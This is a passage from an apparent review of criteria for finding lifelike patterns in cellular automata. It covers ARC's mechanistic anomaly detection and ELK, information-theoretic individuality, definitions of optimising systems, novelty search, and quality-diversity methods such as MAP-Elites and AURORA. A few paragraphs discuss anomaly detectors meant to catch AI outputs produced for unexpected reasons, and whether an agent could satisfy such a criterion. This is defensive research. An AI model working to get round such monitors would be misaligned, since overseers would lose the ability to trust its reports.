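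ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two readings. The gun causes both, but so does the glider, which comes later. The detector would consider only arguments that explain both the correlation in the training data and why A and B each fired in the new case. It would reject the case if any such argument failed to explain the connection between the two readings. For a gun's glider, any explanation of why B fired should have to include that a glider passed through A and met no debris, which already supplies the connection. For two unrelated gliders, an argument could explain each reading separately. ARC was unsure whether this would work, partly because it is unclear what a correlation means in a single case.

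Another problem affects even the easy verdicts, because every new case has some feature that was rare in training, such as one particular cell being live while another is dead. An argument restricted to grids without that feature still explains almost all of the training data, but it does not cover the new case. A detector that allowed such arguments would therefore reject every new case. ARC hoped to exclude restrictions that the rest of the argument never uses, and sketched two ways to do this, but did not show that either works.

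A causal definition also depends on a thing's history. ARC applies the method to strawberries and concludes that an atom-for-atom replica would not count as a strawberry, because its properties come from a copying machine. ARC first considered this a fault but later decided it was correct. This is awkward for artificial life because a search produces patterns in unusual ways. If the latest-common-cause idea fails, the detector may reject a perfect glider because a search program designed the starting grid. The method also needs a regularity that is already frequent in the training data, so it cannot identify a kind of pattern that has never appeared. It is better suited to checking a search's results than to guiding the search.

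### Later work on the method

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sets out the general method and proposes an experiment that comes close to such a search. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means extracting information that a model has but leaves out of its output.) The world is a Game of Life grid of 100 by 100 cells, with sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75), and an agent can insert gliders at the edge. In the training data, whenever the second sensor shows a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has crossed between them. The detector must distinguish these cases from ones where two gliders happen to produce the same timing. The agent could then use the detector to choose actions that clear away debris and send a single glider across.

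ARC expected that training a network to tell the two cases apart would work, but that solving the task through explanations would be harder. Nobody appears to have published a result, so it remains untested whether the criterion would still work if an agent were trying to satisfy it.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested simpler detectors, which flag cases where a language model's internal features differ from those seen in training. Detectors did well on some tasks, but none did well on all. They measure how unusual the model's internal state is, without looking for an explanation of its output.

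David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argued in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that ARC had no working algorithm for the full method and no idea what one would look like. He also expected many false alarms. Suppose thieves send a swarm of tiny robots to steal the diamond, and the AI guarding it defeats them with its own swarm. The diamond is safe, but for such an unusual reason that the detector would probably flag it. The gun's glider raises the same problem. Matolcsi's colleagues agreed that there would be false alarms but expected fewer than he did.

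By 2026 ARC had turned mainly to estimating how neural networks behave without running them on sample inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account, describes anomaly detection as mostly set aside and says nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the group that year, still thinks explanations could help define goals by the causes of regularities. But he wrote in *Returning to ARC* that the group had done little recent work on this because the main obstacle is probably finding explanations at all.

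### Individuals that predict their own future

Another approach ignores where a pattern came from and asks how well its present state predicts its next one. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, wanted a procedure that could identify living individuals on another planet without assuming what they look like. They divide the world into a system S and an environment E, and measure mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The information that the present gives about the system's next state has two parts:

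I(Sₙ, Eₙ; Sₙ₊₁) = I(Sₙ; Sₙ₊₁) + I(Eₙ; Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ)

The term I(Sₙ; Sₙ₊₁), written A*, is the system's autonomy, or how much its present state alone tells us about its next one. The other term, nC, is what the environment adds for someone who already knows the system's state. When nC is zero, the system is "informationally closed". An alternative measure of autonomy, A, gives the environment credit first and counts only what the system adds:

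A = I(Sₙ; Sₙ₊₁ | Eₙ)

A small example shows how these differ. Let S and E each be a single cell with an equal chance of being 0 or 1. They are independent except in the last row.

| What S does next | A* | nC | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its value | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies E | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Becomes 1 if S and E differ, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps its value, where E always equals S | 1 | 0 | 0 |

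A cell that keeps its value is autonomous by both measures, and one that copies E is autonomous by neither. When the next value depends on whether S and E differ, neither cell alone helps predict it, but together they predict it perfectly. In the last row, both cells carry the same information, so one measure attributes the prediction to S and the other to E. Krakauer and colleagues later distinguished organismal, colonial and driven forms of individuality, which differ in how much they depend on their environment and on inherited information.

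To find an individual's boundary, Krakauer and colleagues add variables to the system one at a time until further additions no longer make it more autonomous. But they also show that A* and A can never fall as the system grows, so the boundary can't be found simply by maximising either measure. For example, two cells that each keep a random value have an A* of 1 bit separately and 2 bits together, even though they are unrelated. If the search could choose any boundary, none would score higher than the whole grid.

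The later paper *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* states the criterion differently. It requires that any addition make prediction worse, which can never happen if A* measures prediction. Trying every boundary is also impractical. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that n variables can be divided into system and environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways. For a grid of 64 by 64 cells, that is 2^4096 − 2.

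Fixing the boundary would not be enough if the search could change the rule, because frozen random cells could then rank above a glider when judged by autonomy and closure. Under a rule that leaves every cell unchanged, a 5-by-5 window of randomly set cells has an A* of 25 bits and is perfectly closed. Each of a glider's 16 forms fits into this window in nine positions, giving 144 possible states, so a window that only ever contained one glider could have an A* of at most about 7.2 bits.

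Gliders raise a further problem because they move. A glider soon leaves a fixed window, and a window that follows it requires some other way to locate the glider. In *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory*, Biehl shows that no constant division into glider and environment works. A grid can contain one glider and, further along its path, a second that looks exactly as the first will 17 steps later. No function from the state of the grid to "the state of the glider" can represent both.

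Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, follows lineages to account for patterns that move or have copies. A lineage is a chain of regions, one for each time step, in which the contents of consecutive regions nearly determine each other and changes to an earlier region affect later ones. Two identical gliders are separate individuals if altering one leaves the other's future unchanged.

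Doubrovinski applied this definition to a rule under which a cell becomes 1 when an odd number of its four neighbours are 1. This rule copies any pattern. He proved that a square region q cells wide splits into four separate individuals by step q. But his test for natural boundaries gives the same result for that square as for any other of the same size, even an empty one. He expects the test to favour particular regions only in worlds with self-repairing membranes, and finding a rule that provably produces such membranes remains an open problem. The definition also uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. No program can calculate this length for every string, so a search would need a proxy.

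Doubrovinski connects self-repairing membranes with autopoiesis, Maturana and Varela's idea that living things continually produce their own parts. *Autopoiesis meets mechanistic computation* (Riegl and Thill) presents a program that uses this idea to identify units within a logic gate in the Game of Life. The program analyses an existing system, as do the applications of Krakauer and colleagues' measures to ecosystems and dividing cells. No published search appears to have maximised any of these measures, so the predictions about whole grids and frozen noise come from the formulas alone.

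### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a larger set of starting states towards a small set of target states, even when something disturbs it. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies. A building site also qualifies, because the builders will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. A satellite does not qualify, because a push leaves it in a new orbit.

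Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar made this definition precise for the Game of Life. They place a pattern p in a context c, which is the rest of the grid. The pattern is robust for a target P within a set of contexts C if:

for every c in C, the run that starts with p placed in c reaches a state in P

A pattern seems more like an optimiser if C is large and P is small. It is "retargetable" if a small change makes it robust for a different target, as when someone rotates a glider gun to fire into another part of the grid.

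A glider is like the satellite because nothing restores its course if a collision turns it. An "eater" is more like the ball in the valley. It is a stationary pattern that destroys gliders arriving along a particular line and then recovers its shape. The definition distinguishes patterns that a simple survival test would treat alike.

The definition also admits some patterns that nobody would call optimisers. Krakovna and Kumar first counted the empty grid as an optimising system, because a few stray live cells die and leave it empty again. They then realised that stray cells also die in the empty space around any finite pattern, so every such pattern would qualify. They left open how to measure the sizes of C and P. The choice matters because a designer could add cells that reset to 0 at every step, which multiplies the possible starting states without adding any targets.

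A search that maximised the number of starting states per target state would find something worse, such as a rule that kills every cell at once. On a grid of 64 by 64 cells, that rule takes all 2^4096 starting states to a single blank one, which is the most possible. *Defining optimization* acknowledges that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, although people tend to feel that they "know it when they see it".

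The search by Hamon and colleagues comes closest to testing this definition, although that was not their aim. Their solitons had to reach a chosen position among randomly placed obstacles, which amounts to a narrow target across many contexts. The search worked because the researchers chose both the target and the obstacles. Nobody appears to have run a search that maximises robustness or retargetability in general, so it is not known whether one would find anything that people would recognise as an agent.

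Flint's *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (2021) fixes the target instead. Someone controls the starting state of a square 10^20 cells wide in the corner of a grid 10^30 cells wide, and the rest is filled at random. The task is to make the whole grid resemble a smiley face after 10^60 steps. One reader pointed out that if the opposite corner contained the same pattern rotated 180 degrees and the rest of the grid were empty, the grid would stay symmetrical and could never show a smiley face. Flint then changed the requirement to success with at least 99% of random fillings.

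Flint hypothesises that any pattern able to do this would essentially be an AI, with some means of perceiving its surroundings and acting on them. Several readers disagreed because random regions soon settle into ash that is much the same everywhere, so a fixed program that clears the ash and then draws the face might be enough. One reader proposed counting a pattern as an AI only if it also had to learn its world's rule, or detect regularities in the starting state, for itself.

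## Rewarding novelty instead of progress towards a goal

Every criterion so far describes the result the designer wants, as a score, a list of tests or a definition. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, computer scientists at the University of Central Florida, argued that such a description can keep a search from reaching an ambitious goal. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), they proposed novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones.

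### The argument against objectives

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, give the fullest version of the argument. It runs as follows.

1. A search reaches an ambitious outcome through a series of intermediate forms.
2. Those forms often do not resemble the outcome.
3. A score that measures resemblance to the outcome ranks them low, so a search that follows the score discards them.
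4. A search that keeps forms because they are new will keep many of them.
5. So a search that ignores the goal can reach it more often than one that pursues it.

Lehman and Stanley call the intermediate forms *stepping stones*. The first premise is hard to dispute for any search that works by small changes. They support the second by pointing out that humans look nothing like their flatworm ancestors, and by quoting John Stuart Mill's warning against assuming that the conditions of a phenomenon must resemble it. The checkerboard in density classification is another example, since it appeared several generations before it was useful.

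How well resemblance to the goal guides a search varies from problem to problem. When Mordvintsev and colleagues trained an automaton to grow a lizard, reducing the difference from the target image worked well. Lehman and Stanley hypothesise, based on experience, that resemblance becomes a worse guide as goals become more ambitious.

The third premise describes *deception*. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. The algorithm gets stuck at a local optimum, a candidate that no small change can improve. This differs from specification gaming, where something the designer doesn't want gets a high score. In a deceptive problem, the highest score may belong to exactly what the designer wants, but the scores along the way lead the search away from it. A weakness of this definition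 is that it makes objective-based search fail on deceptive problems by definition. The important question is how many interesting problems are deceptive, which only experiments can settle.

The fourth premise holds only if the number of possible behaviours is manageable. Otherwise, the search will keep endless new forms that lead nowhere. Lehman and Stanley reply that many different candidates behave the same way. A two-legged robot, for example, can fall over in only a limited number of ways. Once the search has found most of them, the easiest new behaviour to find is staying upright for a while.

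Lehman and Stanley also appeal to natural evolution, which produced complex organisms without aiming at any of them. Complex organisms reproduce more slowly than single cells, so reproductive success alone does not obviously favour them. Some biologists even doubt that selection drives the growth of complexity at all, a view that Lehman and Stanley acknowledge is controversial. However, natural selection still removes whatever cannot survive and reproduce, and plain novelty search has no equivalent.

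### How novelty search works

The designer first chooses a descriptor, a short list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, it might be the place where the robot stopped. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Run every candidate in the population and record its descriptor.
2. Measure how far each descriptor is from the nearest others, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier finds.
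3. Add a candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
4. Breed the next generation from the candidates with the highest scores.

The score is called sparseness, because it is high where few earlier candidates have landed:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the candidate, μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours, and dist is a distance measure that the designer chooses. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15.

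For a small example, let k be 3 and let dist be ordinary distance on a map. The goal is at (8, 10), just behind a wall. Three earlier robots drove into the dead end below it and stopped at (7, 7), (9, 7) and (8, 5), and a fourth never left the start at (0, 0). Two new robots now finish their runs:

| New robot | Distance to goal | Distances to three nearest neighbours | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
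| A, at (8, 7) in the dead end | 3.0 | 1, 1, 2 | 1.3 |
| B, at (4, 2) in an unexplored passage | 8.9 | 4.5, 5, 5.8 | 5.1 |

A fitness function based on distance to the goal ranks A higher, while novelty search ranks B higher, but only temporarily. Once two more robots have stopped one unit away from B, a new robot that stops at (4, 2) has neighbours at distances 0, 1 and 1. It scores only 0.7, so later robots have to stop somewhere else to score well. If the passage leads round the wall to the goal, some later robot will probably reach the goal, because it is one of the places where no robot has yet stopped.

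### The maze experiments

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in two mazes, both with dead ends close to the goal. A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to walls and four that gave the rough direction of the goal. The researchers evolved the networks with NEAT, which starts with very simple networks and gradually adds parts. They compared choosing parents by the novelty of the robot's stopping place, by its closeness to the goal, and at random. They kept all other settings the same and ran each version 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 trials in each run.

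| Parents chosen by | Medium maze solved | Average trials needed | Hard maze solved | Average trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Closeness to goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | – |
| Random choice | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 | – |

A later passage of the same paper gives 4 successes rather than 3 for closeness to the goal on the hard maze. With either count, selecting for closeness to the goal did no better than selecting at random. Comparison with the random control also shows that novelty search does more than wander. On the medium maze, solutions found by novelty search averaged 25 connections, compared with 67 for solutions evolved by closeness to the goal.

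*Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) reports a rerun in which fitness-based search never solved the hard maze. Novelty search solved it in 23 runs, compared with 39 out of 40 in the original experiment. Another method, Sugar Search, which scatters rewards around the maze for the first robot to reach them, solved it in 35. Novelty search still outperformed fitness-based search, but it is only one way of spreading out a population.

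Lehman and Stanley then changed the descriptor on the hard maze to test how much the result depended on it. Recording a robot's position 200 times during a trial, which gives a list of 400 numbers, made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into a coarse grid and recording only the final square did little harm either. Even a two-by-two grid, which distinguishes only four behaviours, led to consistent success.

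Using distance from the goal as the descriptor reduced performance much more, and novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Under this descriptor, all robots at the same distance from the goal count as identical, wherever they are. If many robots have already stopped in a dead end 30 units from the goal, a robot 30 units away on the correct route no longer counts as new, and the search may discard the stepping stone it needed.

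### Learning to walk

The second test used a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Its only sensors detected whether each foot was touching the ground. Most early robots fall, and a score for distance favours those that fall furthest, which does little to develop walking. The novelty descriptor was the position of the robot's centre of mass at each second.

Over 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected by distance. The single best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best selected by distance travelled 6.8 metres. About 80% of the novelty runs produced a repeating gait, while more than 40% of the distance runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps.

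These results are weaker evidence for ignoring the goal than the maze results, because the descriptor nearly included the goal. The robots walked on open ground, and most of the empty space was far from the start. Robots that fell early soon filled the area near the start, so travelling further was one of the surest ways to be different. Novelty search therefore largely rewarded progress in this task, although it did not measure it. It still did better than searching with the direct score, probably because it also rewarded unusual early movements that gained no distance.

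### Aiming at images people had already found

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested the argument by adding an objective rather than removing one. They took six images from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and made each image the target of an automatic search. A small network generates each picture by taking each pixel's position and returning its shade. Woolley and Stanley used the website's software, so they knew it could produce every target.

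They scored each candidate by how closely its pixels, and the differences between adjacent pixels, matched the target. They ran the search 20 times for each target, with a population of 150, ten times that of the website, and up to 30,000 generations.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that matched it | Average generations needed | Connections, original and re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
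| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 and 23 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 and 26 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 and 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | – |

To check the score, Woolley and Stanley gave the search the correct network structure for the simplest image and let it adjust only the five connection strengths. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. They conclude that the score is accurate for good matches but misleading for the intermediate images that lead to them. The Eye's ancestors on Picbreeder looked nothing like an eye for about seven generations, and the Skull's included a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A more accurate measure of resemblance would have given these ancestors even lower scores.

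The experiment does not show that a search without a target would find the Skull again. Woolley and Stanley chose images that people had already found, and Picbreeder visitors who tried to make a particular picture usually failed too. The researchers accept this, and suggest judging a search by the range of interesting things it finds instead of by whether it can repeat one. The comparison also changed more than the target, because the website relied on people, who can notice a promising symmetry, while the automatic search relied on a formula.

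An objective that one search method fails to reach may be reachable by another. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) reproduced the Skull exactly by using it as the target for gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust every connection in a network to reduce the error. Gradient descent failed on the network structure that had evolved on Picbreeder, but succeeded once they had rearranged that structure into regular layers.

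Kumar and colleagues, who include Lehman and Stanley, found that the two networks work very differently internally. The evolved network builds a symmetrical shape early and then adds features to it, and changing a single connection may open the mouth or close an eye. The trained network doesn't produce symmetry until its last layer, and changing a connection distorts the picture. This difference doesn't matter if the designer wants only the picture, but the evolved network is a better starting point if later discoveries must build on it.

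### Objections and replies

Novelty is itself an objective. Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, describes novelty search as maximising behavioural novelty instead of task performance, and Lehman and Stanley say that the method explicitly maximises novelty. This does not undermine their argument, which concerns scores that measure resemblance to a chosen outcome. Sparseness does not measure resemblance to any such outcome, and any behaviour that scores well now will score badly once the search has produced it often enough.

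The objection does, however, refute the stronger claim that novelty search frees the designer from saying what matters, because the designer still does so by choosing the behaviour descriptor. *Agent Spaces* (2021) likewise notes that the exploration and diversity a search achieves depend on the beliefs of whoever chose how to describe behaviour.

A more damaging objection is that novelty search fails where most new behaviours are worthless. Lehman and Stanley showed this by removing two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive away into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always do something new by leaving in a slightly different direction. They reply that fitness-based search solved it in only 2 of 100, but novelty search still failed in the other 95 of its own runs. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining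 Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) likewise says that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains".

Critics can also point out that the maze experiments used the goal, since the program checked whether each robot had reached it. This check only ended the run. It did not affect which robots became parents, so without it the same robot would have reached the goal at the same moment. But the check also spares the designer from looking through the results for a success. It suits a target like a spaceship in the Game of Life, which a program can recognise exactly but cannot measure partial progress towards. No such check exists for a "lifelike agent", so novelty search would return a large archive that somebody has to look through.

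A final objection is that the designer can keep the goal, even though a single score can mislead. In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) divided a similar maze into regions and scored a robot's progress in each one separately. To choose a parent, their program put these scores in random order, kept the robots that were best on the first score, then kept the best of those on the second, and so on. A robot that did unusually well in one region could therefore become a parent even if its total score was poor.

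The search failed to solve the maze with one overall score but succeeded when the score was divided by region, and it found the best solution sooner than a method that explicitly maintains diversity. Dividing the score by time worked about as well. Boldi and colleagues did not compare their method with novelty search, and only a designer who already has a score can divide it. But their results suggest that the problem in such mazes is adding everything into one total, and that the goal can still usefully guide the search.

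### Minimal criteria

Lehman and Stanley's own answer to the problem of large spaces is to reward novelty only among candidates that meet some basic requirement. They took the idea from natural evolution, where organisms live in vastly different ways but all have to reproduce. The score becomes:

score(x) = ρ(x) if x meets the minimal criteria, and 0 otherwise

In the maze without outer walls, the requirement could be that the robot stays inside. The robot would then get no reward for driving off in a new direction, but it would still be rewarded for reaching any new place inside the maze. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes such criteria as a yes-or-no survival threshold. Candidates gain nothing by exceeding the threshold, so it doesn't push them all towards one best solution.

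Lehman and Stanley tested this version in *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010). In two maze tasks, it produced solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or fitness-based search. This supports the idea for the kind of problem they designed it for, but two mazes are weak evidence about other substrates.

If no candidate in the first population meets the requirement, every score is 0 and the search is no better than random until one does. With a demanding requirement, the designer may therefore need to evolve a starting candidate separately. A strict requirement can also remove stepping stones, just as a fitness function can. For example, if the only route to the goal passes briefly outside the maze, the rule against leaving makes the goal unreachable.

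In Lenia, a minimal criterion would work much like the survival filters that Chan and others used, and the search would then select the most novel of the patterns that pass. The criterion would exclude dead and exploding patterns, but it would have the same flaws as the filters. A faint texture that stays below the mass limit would pass, and could then be scored as novel every time its appearance changed.

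Brant and Stanley later removed the measure of novelty and relied on minimal criteria alone, evolving mazes and robots together in 2017. A robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it. This method prevents mazes from becoming impossible and needs no descriptor, but it requires two populations that can test each other, which a search for solitons in Lenia does not automatically have.

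### How a search games novelty

Novelty is only a proxy for stepping stones, so a search can produce novel behaviours that aren't stepping stones, most simply through trivial variation. After solving a maze, novelty search can produce endless robots that each stop a fraction of a unit from where others stopped. Lehman and Stanley concede that these robots may become increasingly complex without doing anything a person would find interesting.

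*Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search (2013)* describes a case where extra features were more harmful, in a task where a group of robots had to share a charging station to survive. Novelty search worked well with a descriptor of two features closely related to survival. It did relatively poorly with a longer descriptor that included how much the robots moved and how far they were from the station, because it could explore those features without any of the robots surviving. A longer descriptor did no such harm in another of the paper's experiments, so extra features are a risk mainly when they can vary freely among behaviours that fail at the task.

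Random noise is a more serious problem because it never stops being new. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) calls this the "noisy TV" problem. A program that seeks out things it has not seen before may keep watching a screen of static, because every frame differs from the last. One proposed remedy is to require that new things also be learnable, meaning that an observer can get better at predicting them. Static fails this test because earlier frames don't help predict later ones.

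The danger is greatest when the descriptor is the picture itself. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each live or dead, the distance between two pictures could be measured as the number of cells in which they differ. Two grids of random static would differ in about 5,000 cells, with 95% of such pairs differing in 4,900 to 5,100. A grid containing only a five-cell glider would differ in at most 15 cells from one containing only a pattern of ten live cells.

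Suppose the archive already holds a thousand grids of static and a thousand that each contain one such small pattern. With k = 15, the first glider the search finds has a sparseness of at most 15. The next grid of static has a sparseness of about 4,900, although a person couldn't tell it apart from the thousand before it. Adding it to the archive hardly changes the score of the next one, so the pressure that moved the maze robots out of crowded places has almost no effect here.

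*BR-NS* (2021) gives the general reason. When a descriptor has very many dimensions, a point's nearest and furthest neighbours are often almost equally far away, so distance is a poor measure of novelty. The maze descriptor of 400 numbers avoided this problem because a moving robot's successive positions lie close together and the walls limit where it can go. Most of the 400 numbers therefore follow from the others, whereas each of the 10,000 cells in a grid of static varies independently.

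Lehman and Stanley also credit NEAT, which starts with simple networks and so tends to reach orderly behaviour before chaotic behaviour. Chaotic behaviour is harder to avoid in cellular automata. In Langton's samples, rules with λ well above the first critical value typically produced apparent randomness, and most possible two-state rules lie in that range. A novelty search that compares raw grids would reach these random-looking patterns almost at once, and little would steer it away from them.

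Adding a fitness score to the novelty score can keep a search from favouring behaviours that are new but worthless. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) calls this novelty-augmented optimisation and uses a weighted sum of both scores. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) also adds a fitness objective, because vast behaviour spaces and irrelevant dimensions can make novelty search alone perform poorly. Lehman and Stanley report that when Jean-Baptiste Mouret replicated the maze experiment, novelty alone was fastest, but combining it with fitness produced more exact solutions.

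In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune objects that such combinations still tend to end with one or a few variations on a single theme. He also doubts that rewarding novelty alone could reproduce the growth of complexity seen on Earth. A combined score also requires a fitness function, which a designer looking for "something interesting" does not have.

A designer can keep novelty search from rewarding static by changing the descriptor, the measurements used to compare patterns. If the descriptor recorded only the share of live cells, every grid of static would have a value close to 0.5, and static would soon stop counting as new. But a glider would have the same value as any motionless pattern of five cells, so it wouldn't count as new once the search had found one of those patterns.

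## Choosing which differences between patterns count

A search for variety does not need a score for the target behaviour, but its descriptor similarly influences which patterns it keeps. A poor descriptor can make the search throw away a new kind of pattern as a duplicate, or store thousands of near-copies.

In an example with invented numbers, the descriptor records a soliton's mass and speed, and the program sorts the solitons it finds into boxes that each span 320 units of mass and 0.1 sites per step.

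| Pattern | Mass | Speed | Length in sites | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round soliton | 600 | 0.52 | 40 | Mass 320–640, speed 0.5–0.6 |
| Long chain | 610 | 0.54 | 120 | Mass 320–640, speed 0.5–0.6 |
| Slightly denser round soliton | 650 | 0.52 | 40 | Mass 640–960, speed 0.5–0.6 |

The program groups the chain with the first round soliton and puts the denser copy in its own box, although anyone watching would pick the chain as the odd one out.

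Novelty search measures distances between patterns instead of sorting them into boxes, but the result is much the same. If the program divides mass by 6,400 and speed by 2 to put them on similar scales, the first soliton is 0.010 from the chain and 0.008 from its denser copy. Adding length, divided by 250, raises the distance to the chain to 0.32 and leaves the distance to the copy unchanged. But the designer would have to know beforehand that length was worth measuring.

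### A grid of elites

Quality diversity is search for many different candidates, each the best of its own kind. Its best-known method is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The designer chooses a descriptor, divides its range into a grid of boxes, and chooses a quality score. The program then works as follows:

1. Run some random candidates and place each in the box that matches its descriptor.
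2. Select a stored candidate at random.
3. Vary it by mutation, or by combining it with another stored candidate.
4. Run the new candidate and measure its descriptor and quality.
5. Store it if its box is empty. If the box is occupied, keep whichever of the two has the higher quality.
6. Return to step 2.

Candidates compete only with others in the same box, so a slow soliton can survive even if every fast one has higher quality. A search of this kind produced the gaits of Cully's six-legged robot, so walking on the elbows only had to beat other gaits in which no foot touched the ground.

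Patterns in the same box compete on quality alone, as they would in any search that follows a score. In the example, if the round soliton has a quality of 0.8 and the chain 0.7, the program discards the chain, and it will discard any later chain with the same quality, mass and speed. The designer cannot measure everything, because the number of boxes grows too fast. With 20 divisions per measurement, two measurements give 400 boxes and five give 3.2 million.

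In *Toward Artificial Open-Ended Evolution within Lenia using Quality-Diversity*, Faldor and Cully apply this method to Lenia with a system called Leniabreeder. It searches over the rule's parameters and the starting pattern together, and keeps only patterns within its mass limits. With hand-made descriptors, it filled between 38.5% and 52.2% of the boxes.

Such percentages are hard to interpret. A box may be empty because the search failed to reach it or because no Lenia pattern can occupy it. A designer can also raise the percentage by narrowing the range of the grid, without finding anything new. Coverage is therefore useful for comparing two searches on the same grid, but it is a poor measure of how much of Lenia either has explored.

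### A descriptor learned from the search's own finds

With AURORA, a later quality-diversity method, the designer does not have to list measurements. AURORA uses an autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses a picture into a few numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from them. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture, so the numbers come to represent whatever is most useful for rebuilding. AURORA uses these numbers as the descriptor.

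The program first trains the autoencoder on randomly found patterns. It then selects and varies stored candidates as MAP-Elites does, but compares distances between descriptors instead of using fixed boxes. A new candidate enters the archive if it is far enough from everything already stored, or if it is better than a close neighbour. From time to time the program retrains the autoencoder on the enlarged archive and recalculates every stored descriptor, which can move patterns that had similar descriptors far apart.

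The designer still has to choose a quality score. Leniabreeder rewards stability, by comparing a pattern's encodings at several steps of one rollout. Lorantos and Spector (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, write the score as:

f₁ = −(1/n) × Σ |zᵢ − z̄|

Here zᵢ is the encoding at the i-th of n steps, and z̄ is the average encoding. Suppose the encoding is a single number. A pattern with encodings 3, 3, 3, 3 scores 0, the maximum. One that pulses through 2, 4, 2, 4 scores −1, even if it repeats perfectly for ever. Faldor and Cully acknowledge that their score penalises periodic and chaotic patterns. Within each neighbourhood of the archive, it favours the pattern that changes least. An empty grid would also score 0, which is one reason the search needs its limits on mass.

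Lorantos and Spector tried to loosen the hold of this single score by adding two others:

f₂ = |z̄ − average z̄ of the population|

f₃ = −Σ exp(−|d − dₐ|² / 2σ²), summed over every archive member a

The second score is higher for patterns far from the average pattern. In the third, d is the candidate's descriptor, dₐ is an archive member's descriptor, and σ sets how close two descriptors must be to count as neighbours. A candidate with many neighbours in the archive gets a large negative score.

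The program ranks candidates by domination instead of adding their three scores. One pattern dominates another if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. A candidate ranks higher when fewer archive members dominate it. For example, a pattern with scores of −1, 5 and −2 dominates one with −2, 4 and −3. A third pattern with −3, 6 and −1 doesn't dominate either of them, and neither dominates it. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide how much stability a given amount of novelty is worth. But no pattern can dominate the most distinctive one, however unstable it is, so the search still needs other limits to keep out patterns that explode.

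They compared this ranking with the stability score alone, running each version 50 times for 2,500 generations of 256 candidates. Both versions used AURORA.

| Average in the final archive | Stability only | Three scores | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 3.268 | 3.292 | +0.73% |
| Variance between patterns | 1.093 | 1.103 | +0.91% |
| Compressed size of the recording | 3.861 | 3.820 | −1.06% |

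All three differences are statistically significant but tiny, and Lorantos and Spector call the visible differences between individual patterns subtle. They interpret the smaller compressed size as a sign of more modular structure, but it could equally mean that the patterns were slightly simpler. AURORA already maintained variety in both versions, which probably left little for the new ranking to add.

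### Setting goals and missing them

Goal exploration uses descriptors in another way, by choosing a point in the descriptor space and trying to produce a pattern there. Hamon and colleagues, whose search for sensorimotor agents used this method, note that it began as a model of how curious children explore. The basic algorithm is:

1. Run some random candidates and store each with its descriptor.
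2. Choose a goal, a point in the descriptor space.
3. Find the stored candidate whose descriptor is nearest to the goal.
4. Mutate that candidate and run the result.
5. Store the new candidate with the descriptor it actually reached, even if it missed the goal.
6. Return to step 2.

Hamon and colleagues used many rollouts to adjust a candidate towards each goal, whereas the basic version of the search makes only one attempt at each. A result that misses its goal may still be the best starting point for a later one. When goals lie beyond everything found so far, the search tends to select candidates at the edge of the collection, so it behaves much like novelty search.

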